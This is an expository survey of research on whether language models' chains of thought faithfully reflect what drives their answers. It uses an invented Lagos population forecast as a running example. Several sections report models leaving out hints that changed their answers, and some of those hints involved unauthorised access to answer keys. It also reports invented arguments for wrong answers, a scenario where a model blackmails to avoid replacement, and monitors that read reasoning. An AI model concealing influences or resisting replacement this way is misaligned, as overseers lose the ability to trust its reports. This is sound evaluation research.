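| Questions | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
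|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on easy school science. It also changed many answers on the logic questions but raised accuracy there by only one point, so a model's answers can depend on its written steps without becoming much more accurate.

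Paraphrasing the written reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots did not raise accuracy. On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without the written reasoning.

These results are dated, since the chains averaged four sentences and the model had no special training in long reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no independent way to check how the model actually reached its answers, so they could not say how much weight each test deserved.

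### Thinking steps that barely matter

Reasoning models can write hundreds of sentences before answering, so researchers now often score each step separately. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test every step twice. They make small random changes to the numbers in the step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original final answer moves. Then they do the same with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well, so that the model cannot easily get the answer from those. The True Thinking Score of a step is the average size of the two effects:

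score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering step 3 of the Lagos chain lowers the model's confidence in yes from 90% to 88% when steps 1 and 2 are intact, and from 60% to 30% when they are not. The score for step 3 is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The model relies little on step 3 when the earlier steps are intact, but relies on it much more when they are not. A test that altered only step 3 would have shown just the 2-point drop, making the step look almost useless.

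On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so altering them changed the model's confidence by an average of at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, and some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

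To find when the answer settles, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the chains of three open reasoning models after every sentence and had the model answer each time. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average across the models, the jump came nearer the middle of the chain than the end. Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers excluded questions that a model answered correctly with no chain, so the reasoning helped in these cases.

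They also altered numbers either before or after the jump in gpt-oss-20b's chains. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time if the changes came before the jump and 95% of the time if they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers kept only the text up to the jump for the early changes, but for the late changes they left the intact early text in place, where the model could still read it.

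Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text, including much apparent rechecking, has little or no influence on the answer. But a real check that finds no error should also leave the answer unchanged, so testing whether the rechecking is real requires cases where there is an error to find. Answers also don't always settle all at once. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to end in a particular answer as its reasoning went on. Models that ended up wrong had rarely been heading for the wrong answer from the start, and the thinking model it studied moved toward wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly.

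Commercial models vary just as much. In the sentence-removal experiments by Basu and Chakraborty, deleting one sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning about whether a review was positive changed the answer 0.1% of the time. Given any one of the sentences alone, the model reached the same answer 98% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a review like "very, very slow" needs no argument. When reviews contained conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, removing a sentence changed the answers of three models, including Claude Opus, 28% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for reviews with a single clue. A forecast about Lagos involves weighing fast growth against an uncertain starting figure, so it is probably more like the conflicting reviews.

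The simplest dependence test compares the answer after reasoning with an answer given directly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used this test on 100 school mathematics problems and found that reasoning changed the answer in 54% of GPT-5.2's chains and 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. Sampling more chains should not affect the share in which reasoning changes the answer, so something else in the procedure must have affected the result, and there is little reason to trust any of these figures.

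### Removing the knowledge instead of the text

Deleting a sentence from the chain does not delete the fact from the model. A model that learned Lagos's growth rate in training can use it whether or not the figure appears on the page. Tutek and colleagues therefore try to remove what a sentence says from the model itself:

1. The model answers a question both with and without a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
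2. They take one sentence from the chain and briefly train the model to make its content words less probable, while keeping the model's other output as steady as possible.
3. They check that the model still answers other questions as before. In their experiments it gave the same answer to about 95% to 99% of them.
4. They ask the original question again, without a chain. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful.

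A whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so long chains pass more easily. Across four small models and four question sets, 22% to 71% of chains passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than adding a mistake did. With Llama-3-8B on harder school science questions, for example, unlearning changed 40% of the answers and adding a mistake changed 16%.

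In all of these cases, the model had given the same answer without writing anything. The simplest test would therefore have classified all the chains as unneeded, yet many of them apparently described knowledge that the model was using. In the Lagos example, the model might likewise combine a stored growth rate with a stored population figure before it writes a word, then write down the same reasons. The text would be faithful because it correctly described what caused the answer, even though the text itself did not cause it. Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning written after the answer has settled can still be faithful.

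A negative result is hard to interpret because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another route to the answer, or the sentence may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also asked people to rate how well individual sentences supported the answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning, so the sentences that affected the model's answer were often not the ones people found most supportive.

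### When the model already favours an answer

A model may strongly favour one answer before it starts to reason. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studied whether this affects the reasoning the model writes and how much attention it then pays to that reasoning. Confirmation bias is the human tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief.

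They measured the strength of the initial belief by asking for an answer without reasoning and recording the probability of each option. If the *n* options have probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the measure is the normalised entropy

−(1 / log *n*) × Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ.

Normalised entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly across all options. For the Lagos question, an invented split of 90% yes and 10% no gives 0.47, a fairly strong belief. A split of 60% to 40% gives 0.97, close to no preference.

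The main analysis covered Mistral-7B's answers to commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote less, focused on explaining the answer it reached, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Its reasoning was also more likely to support the answer it had favoured at the start, and the quality of that reasoning made less difference to the final answer. These are correlations, and a model may write less simply because a question is easy.

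A second experiment leaves less room for other explanations. Wan and colleagues gave a model reasoning that another model had written to support a different answer. They used only reasoning that seemed to contain enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the reader model followed this reasoning on commonsense questions.

| Model reading the reasoning | Strong initial belief | Middling belief | Weak belief |
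|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |

All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and none wrote the long, self-correcting chains of today's reasoning models, so the exact figures won't apply to those. The measurement still suits unverifiable claims because it uses only the model's own probabilities. If years of articles about a Lagos of 100 million people have led a model to give "yes" a 95% probability before it reasons, an editor should expect its chain to support "yes". That initial answer may be correct, but the chain adds little independent support for it.

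### Other explanations for the same result

If a model's answer stays the same when a step is removed, the model may have had several ways to reach it. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, so the chain clearly contributed. Yet removing a single sentence changed the answer only 1% of the time. Given any one sentence alone, the model recovered its answer 91% of the time, so it may have worked the problem out again.

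The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested such edits in a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had effects close to zero. When the researchers instead had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail entirely. Handwritten sentences left the surrounding text visibly unchanged about twice as often as the model's own did. If a researcher types "1%" into the Lagos chain and the answer doesn't change, the model may have disregarded the figure because it was out of place.

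A model can also restate an idea later in the chain after a researcher deletes it. Macar and colleagues regenerated the text repeatedly until a sentence's meaning stayed out of the rest of the chain, then measured the effect on the decision. Sentences about self-preservation read like the model's motive for blackmail, but they disappeared after a few attempts and made almost no difference to whether the model chose it. Sentences that laid out the plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the decision. This method needs a great many samples, but it avoids inserting text the model didn't write and prevents the deleted idea from returning.

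Cutting a chain removes information as well as reasoning. If the Lagos chain stops after step 1, the model loses the growth rate along with the argument that used it. *CRoS* rewarded models for scoring well on two truncation measures, including the version based on probabilities. The models' chains shrank to about 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under a reward for correct answers, and a smaller share of their steps was informative. The models apparently learned to write chains that would no longer produce the answer if any part were cut, which raises the score without making the reasoning more honest.

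The format of the chain can also mislead a researcher. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points if the closing statement of the answer was deleted first. The model had mostly been copying the last line. Several models with about 7 billion parameters copied a wrong last line even when all the reasoning above it was correct, and their accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1%, so this may not affect the largest models. Garcia recommends checking first whether the model can answer without any chain, then whether the chain states its answer outright, and then testing every part of the chain. Step 5 of the Lagos chain, "So Lagos will overtake Tokyo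 before 2060", states the answer, so a researcher should remove it before testing the other steps.

Some scores may measure ability instead of faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a score that rates a model as less faithful the more often it gives the same answer with and without a chain. Weak models can get a high unfaithfulness score by always choosing option A. To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. With invented numbers, a model that always picks A gets 100% ÷ 100% = 1. A capable model might give the same answer with and without a chain 90% of the time, but pick the same letter after shuffling only 25% of the time because it changes letter when the correct option moves. It would get 90% ÷ 25% = 3.6.

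After this correction, the unfaithfulness score rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), whereas before it the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.025). Some of the new correlation may come from the correction itself, since shuffling mainly changes the letters picked by models that know the answers. Even so, Bentham and colleagues are right to advise against using this score to measure faithfulness. A model that knows the answer will give it with or without the written steps, so getting the same answer both times is little evidence of whether its explanation reflects how it reached that answer.

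Automatic measures of this general kind also match human judgement poorly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked such measures against the expert labels collected by Shen and colleagues, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of faithful from unfaithful chains. When the model's answer was correct, the measures scored 0.63 to 0.67. When it was wrong, none did detectably better than chance. The experts saw only the text, so some of the disagreement may be their error. For an unverifiable claim, nobody knows whether the answer is correct, so nobody knows which of these results applies.

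### Using the tests on the Lagos question

Researchers can truncate the chain of thought, add mistakes to it, or make the model unlearn its steps without knowing the correct answer, so these tests work as well on a forecast about 2060 as on an arithmetic problem. Paraphrasing the chain or replacing it with filler also works if they count changed answers instead of lost accuracy. The choice of tests depends on access to the model, since unlearning requires the weights and closed models often block edits to the chain.

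The atlas editor can at least compare answers with and without reasoning, if her product lets her switch it off. Suppose she asks ten times each way and gets nine yeses in both cases. The model evidently tends to answer yes even without writing any steps. Its five steps may still describe its reasons correctly, but she should not count them as extra evidence that it worked the question out. If she got five yeses without reasoning and nine with it, the steps would seem to affect the answer, and she would have more reason to examine them closely.

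A researcher who could edit the chain might go further and find that the answer depends on the 3% growth rate. The editor could then look up that rate, and would find that it fits the OECD group's projection but is about three times the rate implied by the UN's. A model that depends entirely on the wrong rate will pass the test and still get the forecast wrong.

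## Testing whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A model's answer can depend on its written steps even when those steps leave out what led the model to write them. Suppose the atlas editor mentions in her question that a demographer expects Lagos to overtake Tokyo. The model may then pick a growth rate of 3% because that rate leads to the demographer's answer. A dependence test would show that the answer depends on the growth rate, but not how the editor's remark affected it. To look for this kind of omission, a researcher can use a hint test, which involves adding a cue that shifts the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

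### How a hint test works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The researcher asks a question and records the model's answer.
2. She asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A demographer thinks the answer is yes."
3. She keeps only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggests.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

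The score is a simple fraction:

score = (changes to the hinted answer whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) ÷ (all changes to the hinted answer).

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions like the one about Lagos and Tokyo, each about a different pair of cities, and it answers no to all of them. When she adds the demographer's opinion, 40 answers change to yes. The reasoning mentions the demographer in 12 of those 40, so the score is 30%.

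Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the researcher repeats the 100 questions without the demographer and gets 10 yeses, then about 10 of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with him. Those cases had no influence for the reasoning to mention, so leaving them out gives a corrected score of 12/30, or 40%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the chance changes differently in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On a multiple-choice question with *n* options, a model that abandons its first answer can move to the hinted option or to one of the *n* − 2 others. They assumed that chance changes spread evenly over all of these. If *p* is the share of answers that move to the hinted option and *q* is the share that move to any of the others, chance accounts for about *q*/(*n* − 2) of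 the moves to the hinted option, and

corrected score = raw score ÷ (1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)).

If there are four options, *p* is 40% and *q* is 20%, the part in brackets is 0.75, and a raw score of 30% again becomes 40%. The formula does not work for a yes-or-no question, because with only two options *n* − 2 is zero. For the Lagos question, the researcher has to ask again without the cue.

The assumption of an even spread is also doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that gets a question wrong once may switch to the correct option on a second attempt without help. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, therefore used only mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, so a lucky guess was unlikely. *CRoS* reduces the problem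 by hinting at wrong answers to open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

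Those models had no special training in long reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested two models that had it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models several types of hint, some correct and some incorrect. One type attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. A third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer.

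On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the improper hints, which included unauthorised access, Anthropic reports 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

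These scores are low, but non-reasoning models seem to do worse. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which the reasoning model R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 did so 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues thought more training on hard problems might help further, because a model that uses its chain of thought more might also disclose more in it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming. Its scores rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

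In another experiment, models were rewarded during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Many of the chains of thought contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. It used 498 multiple-choice questions from general and scientific exams, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 35,856 attempts with a hint, the models changed to the hinted answer 10,276 times (leaving out one type of hint that rarely worked). They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

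Model size barely predicted the score. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes such differences to training, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for the study to isolate the cause. He also did not subtract answer changes that happened by chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young gives three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement.

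### How much depends on the judge

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used the same 10,276 cases to test how much the result depends on the judge. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the chains. Passing the remaining chains to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave the 69.7% reported above.

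The overall figures hide larger differences between types of hint.

| What the hint appealed to | Changed answers | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
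| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Young concluded from Claude's verdicts that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, and most open about breaking rules. But according to the phrase search and the panel, models were most open about the professor's opinion, more so than about either kind of rule-breaking. His conclusion therefore depends on which judge is right.

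The two judges agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases. If each had given the same shares of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 54%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude did not.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of acknowledgement. Suppose a chain begins "The demographer says yes, but let me work it out" and then argues for yes from growth rates. A phrase search counts it as faithful because it mentions the demographer. A judge looking for a statement that the answer depended on the demographer's remark may reject it, because it presents the growth rates as the reason. The model did give a different answer without the remark, so that judge has a point. But the chain would still be useful to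 the editor, because it would remind her of the remark and she could ask again without it.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the phrase search and panel, but seventh according to Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranked ninth according to the phrase search and panel, but third according to Claude.

Young compared his judges with each other and not with human labels, so he could not say which was more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, against their own reading. It agreed with them 80% of the time, but few of the chains mentioned the hint, so a judge could often agree with them by always answering no. Of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint, only 36% did, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it.

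### Hints that appear only in the thinking text

The text a user sees may leave out an influence that the raw chain of thought mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) separately searched the thinking text and the final answer for words connected with each hint, using a slightly different selection of 10,506 cases from the same experiment.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
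|---|---|
| Thinking text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. Step-3.5-Flash left the words out of its final answer in 94.7% of the cases where it had used them in its thinking, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never used them in a final answer, although they appeared in 93% of its thinking texts.

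The thinking text probably acknowledges hints less often than these figures suggest. The search words included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about something else. Young also says the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of a long chain, so the omission need not be concealment. An editor who reads only the final answer will still miss many influences that she could have found in the raw chain.

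### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Some researchers think low scores on these tests are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that nobody fully knows how a model reaches an answer, so nobody can compare the written reasoning with the real process. Researchers instead test whether anything outside the text affected the answer, which is easier. People also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, often because they are unaware of them, and listing every one would take too long. The essay recommends reading the chain of thought in good faith, as an imperfect source that is still much easier to understand than the numbers inside a network.

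A model may also have no practical reason to repeat a hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* observes that models often answer such test questions in fewer than 500 tokens. The hint in the prompt is still close by, so repeating it would add little.

According to the 2024 essay, serious unfaithfulness should occur mainly where training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues is some evidence against this. They rewarded models for choosing the hinted answer, but not for hiding the hint, and the models still hardly ever mentioned it.

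Zaman and Srivastava make the most detailed case for treating an omission as incompleteness. They tested three small models with three types of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the chains failed the hint test in every combination of model and hint. But when the researchers replaced those chains with dots, or made the model unlearn individual steps, the answer often changed. For some models, this happened with more than half of the chains they could test. Many of the chains that omitted the hint therefore contained something that mattered to the answer.

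#### Sampling many chains

If a model leaves out a hint only because it has to select what to write, other chains for the same question may include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each hinted question to find out. They then calculated faithful@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains ended in the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, then for one question

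faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The researchers average this over all the questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 128 chains about Lagos follow the demographer and four of those 40 mention him. A chain drawn at random from those 40 has a 10% chance of mentioning him. If 16 different chains are drawn, the chance that at least one mentions him is 88%.

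With the professor's opinion, faithful@16 came close to 90% for gemma-3-4b and stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose above its starting level for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but a tag or a mark as usable without comment. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, mentioned all three types of cue more often as the number of chains grew, though mentions of the professor's opinion increased most.

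Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise fits incomplete reporting and does not fit a model that is only occasionally faithful, but the formula does not support this. If even a few chains mention the hint, faithful@*k* must rise with *k*, whatever the reason for the other omissions. A flat line near zero means that almost no chain mentioned the hint. The experiment shows that these models could mention the professor and sometimes did, but in the invented example, someone who reads one chain still has only a 10% chance of seeing that mention. Their judge's errors also matter, because a single false detection among 16 chains counts as a success.

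The editor can still use the method. If she generates a dozen chains for the Lagos question and one of them mentions the demographer, she has found an influence that may also have affected the other eleven.

#### Separating the direct effect from the effect through the text

Zaman and Srivastava also asked how a hint reaches the answer when the chain does not mention it. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect between a direct route and a route through something in between. For each question they had two prompts, the plain one (*x*) and the hinted one (*x*ₕ), and the chain that the model wrote for each (*c* and *c*ₕ). They then combined them in ways that would not normally occur and measured the probability *p* of the hinted answer:

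direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

In the first line, the prompt contains the hint and a chain of thought written without it. In the second, the prompt contains the chain written with the hint, but not the hint itself.

Here is an invented example for the Lagos question, with a hinted chain that never refers to the demographer.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of yes |
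|---|---|---|
| Plain | Written without the hint | 20% |
| With the demographer's opinion | Written without the hint | 35% |
| Plain | Written with the hint | 60% |

The direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 40, so most of the demographer's influence passes through the text. For instance, he might have led the model to choose the OECD group's figure for Lagos over the UN's and then reason from that figure.

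The indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets when the hint was the professor's opinion. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. Some chains worked mainly by making the other options less likely. Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its chains made the hinted answer less likely with the metadata hint.

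Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these chains are not purely post-hoc rationalisations. They are right that the text affected the answer. But a model could settle on yes because of the demographer, then write an argument for yes that makes it more likely to answer yes. The indirect effect would be large then too. Part of it could even come from a closing line such as "So Lagos will overtake Tokyo", since Garcia's smaller models readily copied the last line of a solution.

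#### The reply

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". They consider a low score a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but don't think a high score guarantees that the other steps affected the answer or that the chain mentions every important cause.

Their reply is brief and does not address the mediation results. A better reply starts from their requirement that a chain disclose the critical causes of an answer. In the cases that a hint test counts, after the researcher has allowed for chance, the hint determined whether the answer was yes or no, so it was clearly one of those causes. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of the chain may also describe real causes, so failing a hint test does not make the whole chain worthless.

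### When the model needs to write the reasoning down

METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for work it cannot do without writing it down. The models METR tested could tell, without any written reasoning, which answer was indicated by a professor's opinion or by the metadata and grading code that Anthropic had used as clues. METR therefore wrote 131 new clues, many of them harder. One gave the answer as the length of a passage of mock Latin plus 4,002.

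METR's researchers collected 21,272 attempts in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In only three of them, the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor said that it was using one. This standard is looser than the one in most hint tests. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a chain of thought passes if it multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, even if it gives a false explanation of where the sum came from. When METR instead required models to admit using the clue, they did so unreliably, even with complex clues.

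METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions reached without one. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the models often did not mention using. A careful reader can therefore sometimes spot an influence that the chain leaves out.

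This method will probably work less well on the Lagos question, for two reasons. The demographer's opinion is as simple as the professor's, so the model can use it without mentioning it. Also, METR used its detector on mathematics. Ferreira and colleagues found borrowed answers easier to detect there than on commonsense questions, which are more like the Lagos forecast.

Any such test is also less informative when a model rarely follows hints, because its score then rests on a few unusual cases. In METR's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. If the model ignores the demographer, that is a good result for the editor, but she learns little about how openly it would report an influence that did affect its answer.

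### Hint tests on questions with no correct answer

A researcher can run a hint test without knowing the true answer, because she only compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer. The test therefore works on a forecast for 2060 as well as on an exam question, but if she doesn't know the truth, she cannot tell whether the hint made the answer better or worse. A demographer's view is real evidence about Lagos, and a model may be right to give it some weight, but it should not present the result as its own calculation.

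Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied this test to questions of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added cues about the user's political or ethical preferences and counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without them. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model had apparently used to look something up.

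All 15 models disclosed less when they had to infer the user's preference than when it was stated, and less when it came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. The standard for disclosure was stricter than in most hint tests, because the chain had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the user, and mentioning the preference was not enough.

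The comparisons in this study are more trustworthy than the individual rates. Each question had two sides, and the researchers planted a preference for each in turn. A model whose answer didn't depend on the planted preference would still match it half the time, and the score would count these matches as undisclosed influence. Even so, the result is a warning for an editor whose assistant can read her files. A colleague's email claiming that Lagos will soon be the largest city in the world may affect the assistant's forecast, and the chain of thought is less likely to mention that influence than if she had typed the same words herself.

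She can run a small hint test. She asks the question ten times as it stands, ten times with "a demographer thinks yes" and ten times with "a demographer thinks no", starting a new conversation each time. Suppose she gets five, nine and two yeses. The answer evidently follows the demographer's stated opinion, so she can discount the reasoning without having a judge read it. She should use the answers to the plain question, and their even split suggests that the model has no firm view.

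*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) automates part of this. If the explanation does not credit a hint, the system deletes the hint and asks the model again. The paper proves that this gives a perfect score on the hint test if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and a second model correctly identifies which hints the explanation credits. The method stops undisclosed hints from affecting the final answer, but it doesn't make the model disclose more of its reasons.

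All of these methods require someone to suspect a particular influence and be able to add or remove it. The editor can remove the demographer from her question, but she cannot undo the effect of years of articles about a Lagos of 100 million people that the model may have been trained on. Those articles affect its answers to both the plain question and the hinted one, so comparing the two answers will not reveal their influence. A model could mention every planted hint without indicating that its "yes" came from those articles.

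## Comparing answers to related questions when none can be checked

In a consistency check, the editor asks a model logically related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be true. Unlike a hint test, this does not require anyone to suspect a particular influence. Suppose one answer is that Lagos will overtake Tokyo before 2060, and another, from a separate conversation with the same model, is that Tokyo will stay ahead until 2070. The editor then knows that at least one answer is wrong, though nobody will be able to tell her which for decades.

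### Wrong somewhere, whatever the truth

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose answers people cannot check. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so.

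In general, let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be some questions and *f*(*x*) the model's answer to question *x*. The tester looks for a relation *P* between questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between their true answers. The model is consistent if, for every such set of questions,

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

In the football example, *P* is the fact that the winner must survive the group stage, and *Q* is the requirement that a team's probability of surviving the group stage be at least as high as its probability of winning. If the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, but a model can pass any number of these checks and still be wrong.

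Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after the move Leela had recommended. So a system can be excellent overall and still make a gross error in the one answer a person is relying on.

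Bail decisions are hard to check for another reason: people disagree about which ones are right. But a longer criminal record should never help a suspect. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse.

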